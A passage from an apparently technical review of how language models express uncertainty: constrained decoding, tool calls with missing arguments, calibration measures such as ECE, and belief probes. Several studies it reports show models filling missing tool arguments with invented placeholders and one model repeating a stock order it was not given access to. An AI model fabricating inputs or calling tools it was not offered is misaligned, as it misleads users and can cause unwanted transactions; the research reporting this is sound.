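These findings fit with PhantomFill. Constrained decoding mostly removes formatting errors and sometimes helps the model find the right answer when it is on the list, but guarantees a wrong answer when it isn't. In either case, valid output is not good evidence of accuracy. In Singh and colleagues' tests on ordinary text, most models followed the schema more than 95% of the time, but the best one got only 83% of the values right. One reply gave a product's target market as ages "25 to 35" when people at the meeting had said 15 to 35.

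### Missing arguments in tool calls

A tool call can also require a field that the model has no answer for. If a user asks to book a flight without giving a date, the booking function still needs one. Asking the user for the date is usually better than entering null.

In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) tested whether models ask for missing information. They took questions that a tool could answer, removed the information for one required argument, and gave the model four possible replies: call the tool, ask for the missing information, say that it could not help, or answer directly. For open models, they measured which of the four written replies the model assigned the highest probability, so this test was itself a forced choice.

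The Llama models tended to call the tool whatever the question. Qwen models and xLAM, a family trained specifically for tool calls, asked for the missing information more than half the time, but often made it up instead. Even when there were no tools, Llama 3.1 8B preferred a tool call on 67% of questions.

*Calibration is the Bottleneck* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in longer conversations. In 200 of these, the user left out a required argument and supplied it in the next turn. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which the model asked a question and the percentage that the benchmark's grader passed.

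| Model | Asked | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.5 | 41.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.0 | 45.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 85.5 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.0 | 39.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.0 | 41.5 |
| xLAM-2-70b | 8.5 | 74.5 |
| Hammer-2.1-7B | 0.5 | 22.0 |

The model with the best pass rate almost never asked for a missing argument. When models did not ask, they often filled the gap with placeholders such as "my_token" or "card123". The grader missed this because it skipped the turn with the missing argument and checked the system's state only after the user had provided the real value. A leaderboard based on that grader could reward a model for guessing.

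A premature call to a real system can do damage before anyone corrects it. In a related test, Zhao and colleagues hid the function for placing stock orders. The 8-billion-parameter xLAM-2 called it anyway, with the right arguments. When the function came back in the next turn, the model called it again and created a duplicate order.

The asking rates are imprecise. Zhao and colleagues counted a conversation if the model asked a question at any point, and they identified questions by looking for typical phrases, so some models may have asked about something else. The rates also vary with the setting. GPT-5.4's rate was 44% in the first test, but on another benchmark, with simulated airline and shop customers, it asked in all 36 tasks that called for it, as did the 8-billion-parameter xLAM-2.

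Training can teach models to ask, but it can also make them too cautious. Ross and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on standard tool-calling data. When the model was given questions without any tools, it called non-existent ones 19% of the time. It scored 62.2% on ordinary tool calls. Adding examples of asking and declining reduced the rate of non-existent calls to 7%, but also lowered the score on ordinary calls to 57.5%. A method that showed the model a good and a bad reply to each question worked better, with a non-existent call rate of 1.2% and a score of 62.5% on ordinary calls.

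Telling a model not to call a tool is riskier. Zhao and colleagues intercepted suspicious calls and had the model reply again without a tool. The model asked questions and declined more often, but the pass rate fell in 11 of 12 comparisons because many of the interceptions came when a tool call was appropriate.

### Forced calls

Ross et al. and Zhao et al. let models reply in ordinary text, but developers can prevent this. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer a setting that makes the model call a tool on every turn, either any tool or a particular one. With that setting, a model that lacks a required argument cannot ask for it in ordinary text.

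Lee's experiment comes closest to testing this. It restricted three small Qwen3 models to answering with one of ten tool names or "None", so they could still decline. The test used 200 requests that one of the tools could handle and the same 200 with that tool missing from the list, in both English and Korean.

Compared with free text, the restriction reduced how often models correctly declined in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 percentage points, and clearly increased it in none. But it made models better at choosing a tool when one was suitable. For the smallest model in English, correct tool choices rose from 16.5% with unrestricted one-line replies to 43% with the restriction, while correct declines fell from 59% to 35.5%.

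Models declined less when "None" was on the list. One likely reason is that a small model can decline in many ways in prose, and the mask blocks all of them except one word. Their probability then goes to the remaining options, which are mostly tool names. Lee's measurements partly support this. Blocked probability below about 0.48 had no visible relationship with how much the restriction harmed the response, but above that level the relationship was strong. In the sentiment example, the blocked probability was 0.94.

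Lee also found that, of 698 correct declines that appeared only when the restriction was enforced, 545 replaced replies with no readable answer. Most of the repairs therefore made replies readable and don't indicate better judgement. The largest model tested had only 4 billion parameters, and stronger models may cope better.

A schema can also block tool calls by accident. Lee describes a study by Li and colleagues in which a JSON schema for the final answer stopped open models from using tools at all, because the schema didn't allow the bracket that opens a tool call.

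### Schemas that can record partial beliefs

The simplest remedy, which Usman recommends, is to put an escape value in every required closed list. OpenAI's schema feature has a separate refusal field, but it is meant for requests the model declines for safety reasons, not for missing evidence.

Escape values are the best-tested design, and the results depend heavily on the model. They worked for GPT-5.5 and mostly for Opus 4.8, but hardly at all for Sonnet 4.6 or most of the small models in PhantomFill. *CLAIMDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern when 30 models checked claims against large databases, labeling each one entailed, contradicted or "not enough info". GPT-5-mini chose the last label for 78% of the claims that the database could not settle, and was nearly always right when it did. Qwen3 8B chose it for 94% of them, but also for so many other claims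 that it was right only 45% of the times it used the label.

So small models ignored the escape value in one test and overused it in the other. In PhantomFill, a like count was easy to guess. In CLAIMDB, models had to write database queries, and a model that failed to find the answer may have treated it as missing. "Not enough info" does not distinguish between a database that lacks the information and a model that could not find it.

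A status field with a short reason could separate those cases. Its values might include "found", "not in source", "sources conflict" and "search failed". Ferguson and colleagues already score null, which marks a field as deliberately empty, differently from a field that the model left out. Opus 4.8's improvised "insufficient_data" reply shows that at least one model can produce such a status field unprompted, but PhantomFill did not test a schema that contained one. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) provides some indirect evidence that reasons help, although in that study they went from a tool to a model. The search tool sometimes refused to return results for unanswerable questions. Two models, Claude Haiku and Qwen3-8B, abstained 83.7% of the time on average when the refusal included an explanation, compared with 79.5% for a bare refusal and 79.4% for an empty list.

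An escape value or status field still cannot express "not A" or "B or C". For that, a schema needs a list. In the rash example, the exclusion-only respondent could return:

```json
{
  "status": "narrowed",
  "reason": "The patient started A after the rash appeared",
  "candidates": ["B", "C", "D"],
  "excluded": ["A"]
}
```

The two-way respondent would list A and B as candidates and C and D as excluded. The leaning respondent would list all four drugs as candidates. Recording their preference for A would require probabilities or a separate field for the favourite.

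If every drug has to be in one list or the other, the second list adds nothing. Two lists are useful when the source has no information about some drugs, which can then be left out of both, or when the right answer may be missing from the schema. A model could contradict itself by putting A in both lists, so the receiving program should check for overlap. The candidates array should not have a minimum length above one, because a model that is sure of B would then have to add a drug it had ruled out. The developer also has to define what an empty array means, since it could mean that none of the drugs caused the rash or that the model did not assess them.

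A design with one field per value avoids some of these problems. Each drug gets its own field, which must be "ruled out", "possible" or "no information". The model then has to give an answer for every drug and cannot put one drug in two categories. This would be practical for four drugs but clumsy for a list of several hundred diagnoses.

The evidence for these list designs comes from exam-style questions. *Check The Scoreboard* asked for a list of excluded options in JSON, and many models scored worse than if they had excluded everything except their top answer. Researchers have also tested formats that accept several candidate answers. Neither PhantomFill nor the studies of answerable fields used a schema with an excluded-values list. PhantomFill's inputs would not have suited one, because a post without replies gives no grounds for ruling out one reaction and keeping the others. A suitable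 input would be a post with a few visible replies, all angry, and hundreds hidden. A model could then exclude "entirely positive" without choosing between "negative" and "mixed".

A list of candidates does not help with a tool call if the function accepts only one value. A developer who has to force a call could add another function that sends the user a question. A model that had narrowed the city to New York or Boston could then call that function to ask which one the user meant. Developers have reason to test this before relying on it, since Lee found that small models often picked a tool even when "None" was available.

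## Measuring calibration from a single answer

A developer whose program accepts only one value per field can add a second field for the model's confidence in that value. Testers usually summarise the calibration of these confidence reports in one number, the *expected calibration error* (ECE).

### Expected calibration error

The tester sorts the answers into groups, or bins, by confidence. In each bin, the tester takes the gap between the average confidence, conf(*B*<sub>m</sub>), and the share of right answers, acc(*B*<sub>m</sub>). ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

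ECE = Σ<sub>m</sub> (|*B*<sub>m</sub>|/*N*) × |acc(*B*<sub>m</sub>) − conf(*B*<sub>m</sub>)|,

where |*B*<sub>m</sub>| is the number of answers in bin *m* and *N* is the total. Here is an invented example with 100 answers in three bins.

| Answers | Average confidence | Right answers | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.55 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
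| 30 | 0.95 | 27 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.015 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.08, so the confidence is off by 8 percentage points on average. A perfect score is zero, but reaching it doesn't require any knowledge. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) points out that a system that answers yes/no questions at random and always reports 50% confidence has a perfect ECE.

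### The same score for different beliefs

Suppose one respondent is in the leaning state about 100 patients with rashes, and another is in the two-way state about 100 others. Both name drug A every time with 49% confidence. If their beliefs are accurate, the actual causes should come out like this:

| Belief state | A | B | C | D | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning | 49 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 0 |
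| Two-way | 49 | 47 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

With only 100 patients, chance would typically move the count for A by about four, so the measured ECE would be slightly above zero. Apart from this noise, the two respondents score the same, because ECE depends only on the column for A. But only the two-way respondent has a good second choice if the doctor rules out A, so a perfect ECE doesn't show that the test captured what the respondent believed.

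This doesn't matter for some decisions. A doctor who only has to decide whether to trust "A" or order another test needs to know how likely A is to be right, and ECE measures how closely such probabilities match how often the answers are right.

A stricter standard, *canonical calibration*, covers the whole distribution. If a respondent reports probabilities *q* = (*q*<sub>A</sub>, *q*<sub>B</sub>, *q*<sub>C</sub>, *q*<sub>D</sub>), then among all the cases with that report, each option has to be right as often as the report implies:

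P(option *i* is right | report = *q*) = *q*<sub>i</sub> for every *i*.

Calibration of the top answer requires only that the favourite be right as often as its reported probability implies. *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors* (2023) describes this as the weakest form of calibration. If the two-way respondent reported 0.49 for A and 0.17 for each of the others, they would pass this weak test but fail the strict one, because B would be right 47% of the time.

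Testers rarely use the strict standard because it requires many cases with the same report. Even if every probability is rounded to a multiple of 10%, four options allow 286 possible reports and ten allow 92,378. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) describes canonical calibration as infeasible to verify with as few as four or five options. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that the number of cases needed grows exponentially with the number of options.

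An easier compromise is to check each option's probabilities separately. The choice of test can change which method looks best. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) notes that one popular correction for overconfidence beats a rival when only the top answer is checked, but loses to it when each option is checked separately.

### Lettered options and "none of the above"

In the best-known early study of calibration in language models, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic's base models, with up to 52 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. They measured confidence by the probability the models assigned to each letter. The largest models were well calibrated on MMLU, on logic puzzles and even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size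 and with worked examples.

Their charts used the probabilities of all the options, which is a harder test than checking only the favourite. But the charts pooled the options, so errors could cancel. Suppose the two-way respondent again reports 17% for each of B, C and D. Over 100 patients that makes 300 reports of 17%, of which 47 + 2 + 2 = 51 are right. Since 51 is exactly 17% of 300, the pooled chart would look perfect.

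Kadavath and colleagues also noted that a model can do well on such questions just by comparing the options. To test whether it could judge each option independently, they replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy on MMLU fell sharply, and calibration for that option became much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and 20 worked examples did not help. (Tam and colleagues later found that accuracy could collapse in this way while confidence hardly changed.) The good calibration on ordinary questions therefore depended partly on the guarantee that one of the listed answers was right.

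The models did better when they labeled one proposed answer at a time as true or false. The largest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 100%, where it was overconfident. This suggests that the models had some ability to reject wrong answers but did not use it when "none of the above" was an option.

Kadavath and colleagues also looked briefly at a model tuned with RLHF. It was badly overconfident, but raising the *temperature* to 2.5 largely fixed this on three different tests. This means dividing the model's raw scores by 2.5 before turning them into probabilities. With two options, a probability of 95% becomes about 76%. The order of the options stays the same.

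### Newer models

Tuning still harms calibration in newer open models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares base and tuned versions of six models on MMLU. Its ECE figures use the probabilities of all four options, whereas those of Kadavath and colleagues use only the top answer, so the two papers' figures are not comparable. The table shows four of the six models.

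| Model | Accuracy, base (%) | Accuracy, tuned (%) | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 | 79.3 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 | 83.2 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 | 74.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 | 58.1 | 0.06 | 0.42 |

The tuned models are slightly more accurate but less well calibrated. The tuning itself caused most of the loss in calibration, and the chat format, which divides the text into user and model turns, added a little.

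Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then showed the models each of the four options in turn and asked for a percentage confidence in it. ECE for the tuned models in chat format ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. A model that gave 95% confidence to all four options would have an ECE of 0.70, since only a quarter of them are right. So some of these models apparently gave high confidence to nearly every option, including ones they would not have chosen, and such reports can't show which answers a model has ruled out.

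The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own turn than when the same answer appeared in the user's turn. The average difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked. Moving the answer to the user's turn reduced ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average.

The answer format can distort probabilities too. In *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, Porcedda (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, on 365 items where the right probability was known. An item might state the probability of an event or give figures to calculate it from. When asked for the probability that a statement was true, Jev was off by 8 points on average. When it had to choose between "True" and "False", the probabilities it assigned to the two options were off by 24 points.

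Porcedda's explanation is that Jev gives some probability to a third state, "uncertain", which the forced choice drops before rescaling the rest. In one example, Jev's hidden probabilities are 0.40 for true, 0.37 for uncertain and 0.23 for false, so "True" gets 0.40/(0.40 + 0.23), or about 63%. Software that acts on the 63% would treat the statement as true, although Jev gives it a probability of only 40%.

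Constrained decoding causes the same distortion when it removes an escape value, but the evidence for it here is indirect. Porcedda inferred the "uncertain" share by fitting a curve to Jev's answers in other formats. Reversing the curve cut the average error from 24 to 12 points on the same items he had used to fit it. This shows that the error is systematic, but other hidden processes could produce a similar curve.

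### Questions with several right answers

Another common way to measure confidence is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) shows that this fails when a question has more than one right answer. Its benchmark, MACE, contains 12,000 questions on six topics, such as award winners, rivers and prime numbers. Each question asks for one answer but has one, two, four or six right answers. For example, a question might ask for one person who won a certain prize between two given years, and a wider range of years makes more answers correct.

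Wang, Ni and colleagues tested 15 ways of measuring confidence on nine models. The table gives averages for Llama 3.1 70B, in percent.

| Measure | One right answer | Two | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Agreement among 20 answers | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Stated confidence in one answer | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |
| Highest stated confidence among several guesses | 81.9 | 73.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
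| Probability of "true" when checking its answer against other candidates | 88.1 | 87.8 | 87.1 | 87.8 |

As the number of right answers to a question grew, the model was right more often, but its answers agreed with each other less. Agreement was close to accuracy on questions with one right answer but 26 points below it on questions with six.

A model that can give several right answers will switch between them when asked repeatedly. Asked 20 times for an over-the-counter headache drug, a model might name acetaminophen 6 times, ibuprofen 12 times and something wrong twice. It is right 90% of the time, yet the agreement score for acetaminophen, the share of answers that match it, is only 30%. A model that gave six right answers equally often and never made a mistake would have an agreement score of about 17% for each.

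The problem is worse when a model knows more of the right answers. As the number of right answers rose from one to six, agreement fell by 15 points for Llama 3.1 70B, but by only 6 points for the 8B version, which knew fewer of the answers.

The proposed repair adds up the probabilities that the model gave to all 20 of its sampled answers, instead of using only the most common one. Wang, Ni and colleagues judged it by *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random would score 50%. On a mix of all four kinds of question, the repair scored 76.7% and agreement scored 75.3%. On questions with one right answer, the two scored nearly the same, at 80.5% and 80.2%.

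That gain is small, and the result is not a confidence in the usual sense because the sum counts an answer each time the model repeats it and can therefore exceed 1. Researchers can use the sum to rank answers by how far to trust them, but they would have to convert it before reading it as "70% sure" or calculating an ECE from it.

Having several right answers is also different from being unsure which answer is right. Only one drug caused the rash, so a respondent who says "A" half the time and "B" half the time knows that one of those answers is wrong. Someone who alternates between acetaminophen and ibuprofen may know that both are right, but would have about the same agreement score.

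Adding up confidence confuses the two conditions in the opposite direction. The two-way respondent's confidence in A and B adds up to 0.96, which is right for "A or B" but far too high for either drug alone. For the headache question, 0.96 would be the right confidence in whichever drug the model named. Testers have to know which kind of question they are asking before choosing between agreement and a sum.

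Asking about each candidate separately could distinguish the two respondents. The headache respondent should be highly confident in both drugs, and the two-way respondent should report 0.49 and 0.47. In MACE, checks of this kind were much less sensitive to the number of right answers, as the last row of the table shows. But the model was far too confident, with confidence of about 88% whether its accuracy was 48% or 62%. The check in that row also ranked answers less well than agreement did.

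### Asking for several candidates

A tester can also ask a model for several guesses at once, each with a probability. Psychologists had found that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives, and in 2023 Tian and colleagues tried the same approach with models. The table shows GPT-4's ECE on trivia (TriviaQA), school science (SciQ) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

| Dataset | One guess | Two guesses | Four guesses |
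|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.041 |
| SciQ | 0.201 | 0.140 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.350 | 0.315 | 0.198 |

Asking for four guesses greatly improved GPT-4's calibration on the two datasets where it was overconfident and slightly worsened it on trivia, where it was already well calibrated. Much of the gain seems to have come from lower stated confidence overall. Tian and colleagues also calculated a Brier score for the top guess after correcting each method's confidence with a single temperature. On this score, four guesses did slightly worse than one on SciQ (0.185 against 0.165) and TruthfulQA (0.245 against 0.227).

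In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) asked models for every plausible answer, with probabilities that had to add up to 1. For open questions, the list included "none of the above" to cover answers the model had not listed. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.26 with one stated confidence, 0.18 with two guesses and 0.14 with a full distribution. On open questions, it was 0.28, 0.19 and 0.10.

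The "none of the above" entry mattered most for a small model. Removing it raised Qwen3-4B's ECE on open questions from 0.33 to 0.50, and GPT-4.1's from 0.10 to 0.13. Without that entry, a model that cannot list every answer must still make its probabilities add up to 1, so it has to assign too much probability to the answers it does list.

The method worked less well on olympiad mathematics, where Qwen3-4B's ECE rose from 0.24 to 0.31 and its accuracy fell from 73% to 67%. Wang, Ma and Liu suggest that a calculation usually leads to one answer, so the model has no real alternatives to list. Further training largely reversed the decline.

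Such a distribution could distinguish a leaning belief from a two-way one, and it is the closest that calibration research has come to asking models for a whole belief state. But both studies scored only the top guess. They show that listing alternatives can make confidence in that guess better calibrated, but they don't show that the probabilities given to the alternatives are right.

In *Hearsay or Fact?* (October 2026), Jhang asked models for the probability of a single statement, either as one number or as five estimates with weights. The five estimates all concerned that statement and were not rival answers. For each of up to 240 everyday scenes, the models gave a probability before and after reading a sentence that made the statement more or less likely.

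Averaging five estimates made extreme answers rarer in all 15 setups that Jhang tested. The share of probabilities at or below 5%, or at or above 95%, fell from 42% to 5% for OLMo-2-7B and from 25% to 14% for GPT-6.1 Sol. But the averages often moved less in response to new evidence. The mean shift in the right direction fell from 20 points to 6 for OLMo-2 and from 25 to 23 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no clear drop.

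For small models, the more moderate numbers partly reflected a weaker response to evidence, while strong models lost little or none of their responsiveness. Jhang doesn't say which method gave better probabilities, because the data record only the direction in which each sentence should move the estimate. This method also can't reveal beliefs about rival statements, since it averages the five estimates into one probability for one statement.

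### Reports, outcomes and beliefs

All these studies compare a model's report with the correct answer rather than with what the model believed, and the two comparisons can give different results.

A respondent can be perfectly calibrated while holding back information. Suppose the two-way respondent always reports 0.49 for the favourite and 0.17 for each of the others, and the close rival is B, C or D equally often. Over many patients, each of those three will be the cause in 17% of cases. The reports are then calibrated even in the canonical sense, although the respondent knew each time which drug was the close rival. The Brier score would be 0.67, worse than the 0.54 from honest reports. But an honest leaning respondent would also score 0.67, so a tester who didn't know the respondent's beliefs would have no reason to suspect anything.

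A poorly calibrated report can also describe a belief accurately, as when someone who sincerely believes a common myth reports 95% confidence in it. So a model's overconfidence on TruthfulQA could come from a false belief or from a report that overstates a weak one, and we can't tell which from ECE.

Different ways of asking also produce different numbers from the same model. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) compared the probabilities models stated with how often they gave each answer when asked repeatedly. For GPT-4.1-mini, the stated probabilities were overconfident and the frequencies worked better, but for GPT-5.4-nano, the frequencies were more overconfident. A tester who wants good forecasts can use whichever measure is better calibrated for each model, but that measure isn't necessarily the more accurate record of what the model believes.

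A model can also report a different probability when asked the same question again. When Jhang repeated the same request for a single probability, the answer moved by 10 points on average for Qwen3-8B and by 2 points for GPT-6.1 Sol. *SAGE* (2026) notes that one response cannot show whether a model would give a similar one next time.

Porcedda's items avoid one of these problems because they compare a report with a known probability instead of a single outcome. But they still don't measure belief. A model that misapplied Bayes' rule and faithfully reported its result would score as badly as one that got the right result and misreported it.

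## Inferring belief from repeated questions and internal activations

A model's stated probability can change with the wording of the question, so researchers have looked for better evidence of what it believes. Some ask many related questions and work out which belief would best explain all the replies. Others look for signs of the belief in the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

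### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder used 16 prompts for each case, all about the same yes/no event. One prompt asked for a probability, two asked for a choice from five levels of likelihood, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen a patient. Besides kidney disease, the cases covered Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and social-science experiments, where the model had to say which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

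Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. One prompt might give the model a rule to screen anyone with at least a 33.3% chance of disease. Another would describe missing a case as twice as bad as a needless screening, and the third would offer a bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one if not. A respondent who maximises expected value should treat all three alike.

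Smolin and Wilder assumed that the model has a hidden degree of belief *z* in each event, between 0 and 1. If *p*<sub>j</sub> is the probability that it answers yes to decision *j*, then

log[*p*<sub>j</sub>/(1 − *p*<sub>j</sub>)] = *a*<sub>j</sub> + *b*<sub>j</sub> log[*z*/(1 − *z*)], with *b*<sub>j</sub> > 0.

*a*<sub>j</sub> reflects how readily the model says yes to that prompt, and *b*<sub>j</sub> reflects how strongly its answer depends on the belief. For example, with *a*<sub>j</sub> = 2 and *b*<sub>j</sub> = 1, the model would say yes half the time when *z* is 12% and 88% of the time when *z* is 50%. The stated probability varies randomly around *z* itself.

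The formula deliberately restricts how answers can depend on *z*. Without limits, a single number could encode any 16 answers in its decimal places, and a good fit would mean nothing. The formula requires *b*<sub>j</sub> to be positive, so a stronger belief must always make a yes more likely. For the most capable models, a fit based on two of the three domains still accurately predicted decisions in the third.

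Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models may still have a fairly consistent belief but turn it into decisions differently depending on the wording. The strongest models showed little of this effect.

Only one prompt asked for a probability, and the most important result for forced choice is how well that probability predicted the other 15 answers. Smolin and Wilder compared predictions made from the probability alone with predictions of each answer from all the rest. For the best models, the probability alone gave over 90% of the full set's improvement over chance. For weak models, it gave much less.

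This is the strongest evidence that one well-chosen report can be enough. But that report was a probability, not a choice from a list, and the model was prompted to reason before giving it.

The result probably does not extend beyond yes/no events. If the event is "drug A caused the rash", the leaning and two-way respondents both have *z* = 0.49, so they should answer all 16 questions the same way. Smolin and Wilder tried adding a second hidden number, and it did not improve the predictions, but this is expected when every question is about the same yes/no event.

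The belief can also depend on the model's reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. So a tester is partly measuring a belief that the model formed in that conversation and might not form in another.

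### Asking about "not A" and "B or C"

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested exclusions and disjunctions directly. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels. In 100 of them, the model judged whether one sentence implied a second, contradicted it or left it open. In the other 60, it judged whether passages from medical research supported a yes, a no or neither. Every prompt said that exactly one label applied. For each label X, Li and colleagues asked whether the label was X, whether it was not X, and whether it was one of the other two, Y or Z.

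They tested Jev and an open-weight language model, Qwen3.8-27B, with its reasoning switched off. They read Qwen's next-token probabilities for "yes" and "no", and for the first two kinds of question they also had it write out probabilities. The table shows the average probability of "yes". Because exactly one of three labels applies, coherent answers must average one third for single labels and two thirds for the other questions, regardless of the evidence.

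| Question | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen, token probabilities | Qwen, written probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it X? | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Is it not X? | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Is it Y or Z? | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.43 | Not asked |

Neither system's beliefs about "or" statements were coherent. On average, Jev gave "Y or Z" 14 percentage points less than the sum of its probabilities for Y and Z. Qwen's shortfall was only 4 points, but this overstates its coherence, because Qwen gave all three kinds of statement too little probability. Answers for "not X" and "Y or Z" also differed by 6 points for Jev and 11 for Qwen, although the two statements describe the same outcome here.

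Jev did better on exclusions. The sum of its probabilities for "X" and "not X" differed from 1 by an average of 0.064, and the errors were mostly on items where it was unsure. Variation between repeats of an identical question would account for only about 0.013 of that.

Qwen's token probabilities missed by 0.293. In 196 of 480 pairs, "no" was more probable than "yes" for both a statement and its negation. When X was "entailment", the label for a first sentence that implies the second, Qwen's probability of "yes" averaged 0.11 when the question was whether that label applied, and still only 0.42 when the question was whether it did not. Its misses were about as large when it was confident about X as when it was not. A tester who asked only "Is it X?" would often conclude that Qwen had ruled X out, in cases where asking only "Is it not X?" would suggest that it had not.

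Some of this comes from the measurement method. Qwen's written probabilities missed by 0.122 and erred in the other direction. Qwen accepted both a statement and its negation in 47 pairs and rejected both in 10. Li and colleagues used one wording for each kind of question, so they could not separate logical errors from ordinary sensitivity to phrasing. They also cite a study in which GPT-5 gave almost perfectly consistent probabilities for statements and their negations, so stronger models that reason first may handle disjunctions much better than Qwen did.

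A system could also pass every one of these coherence checks without any information about the items, simply by always answering one third for a single label and two thirds for the other questions.

The safer way to measure a model's confidence in "B or C" is to ask for one distribution over all the options and add the probabilities of B and C. This guarantees a coherent result, but the model might give a different figure if asked about "B or C" directly. Jev's probabilities for a label differed by 9 points on average between the yes/no question and the question that listed all three labels, and Li and colleagues advise against combining probabilities from the two kinds of question.

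### Asking separately or together

Putting related questions in one prompt can make the answers more consistent. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked each model for the probabilities of A, B, "A and B" and "A or B", both in separate conversations and together in one.

One item describes Tomasz, who spends his weekends hiking with a camera and keeps a notebook of the birds he has seen. Statement A fits this description (for example, he belongs to a birdwatching club), while statement B is less likely (for example, he drives a long-haul truck). "A and B" can never be more probable than B, but people often rate it higher because A makes the combination sound right.

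The table shows the probability of "A and B" minus the probability of B, in percentage points, averaged over 20 such items. A coherent respondent's figure would never be positive.

| Model | Asked separately | Asked together |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −1.4 | −3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1.5 | −3.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | −1.1 | −4.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.1 | −3.3 |
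| gpt-oss-120b | 9.6 | −7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0 | −2.8 |

When the questions were asked separately, the two open-weight models at the bottom of the table made the classic mistake by a wide margin. The stronger models did not make it on average, though an average near zero does not rule out mistakes on individual items. When the questions were asked together, every model had a negative average.

Consistency across separate conversations is better evidence of a stable belief than consistency within one, because the model cannot copy or adjust its earlier answers. A model that can see all four statements can adjust its numbers to fit together, and separate conversations add random variation. The greater consistency of the joint answers therefore does not show that they are closer to what the models believed.

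Jhang also gave four models, including Qwen3-8B, problems with three options, exactly one of which was right. The correct probability of each option was known. When the models rated each option in a separate conversation, the three figures added up to 100.3% on average, but individual sets must often have added up to noticeably more or less than 100%, because rescaling each set to exactly 100% cut the average error from 8.4 to 7.0 points.

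When the models rated all three options in one reply, with no instruction about the total, the error after rescaling was 7.4 points, compared with 8.7 when they were told to make the figures add up to 100%. The difference is small, and Jhang could not confirm that the models picked the right option more often. Still, a developer who wants a distribution has some reason to ask for figures without requiring a total, then rescale them.

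### Reading activations with a probe

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. To build one, researchers record the activations while the model reads statements whose truth they know, and then train the classifier to tell the true ones from the false ones. Most such probes are linear. They compute

*g* = *h* · *θ* + *β*,

where *h* is the list of activations, *θ* is a list of weights and *β* is a constant. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. The further a statement's activations lie along it, the more likely the probe is to label the statement true.

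Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that earlier probes rest on a mistaken assumption:

P(true) = 1 − P(false).

They say that a model may have too little information to support either a statement or its negation. They call a statement *true* for a model if the support for it reaches a threshold, *false* if the support for its negation does, and *neither* if both fall short.

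The equation is correct as a rule about probabilities, and it leaves room for a third category. If both thresholds are 0.9, a model that gives a statement and its negation 0.5 each satisfies the equation, and the statement still counts as "neither". Such statements could sit halfway between true and false on a single line, but experiments are needed to show whether they do.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built three datasets, totalling about 22,700 statements, on the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. About 6,300 were "neither", because they concerned things that do not exist, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." About half the statements in each dataset contained "not". The researchers tested 16 open-weight models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families.

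Three of the probes were trained only on true and false statements. To allow a third answer, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added conformal prediction, which turns a score into a set of plausible labels, and counted a statement as "neither" unless exactly one label was plausible. Even so, the probes often confidently labelled statements about invented things as true or false. They also performed poorly on subjects outside their training data.

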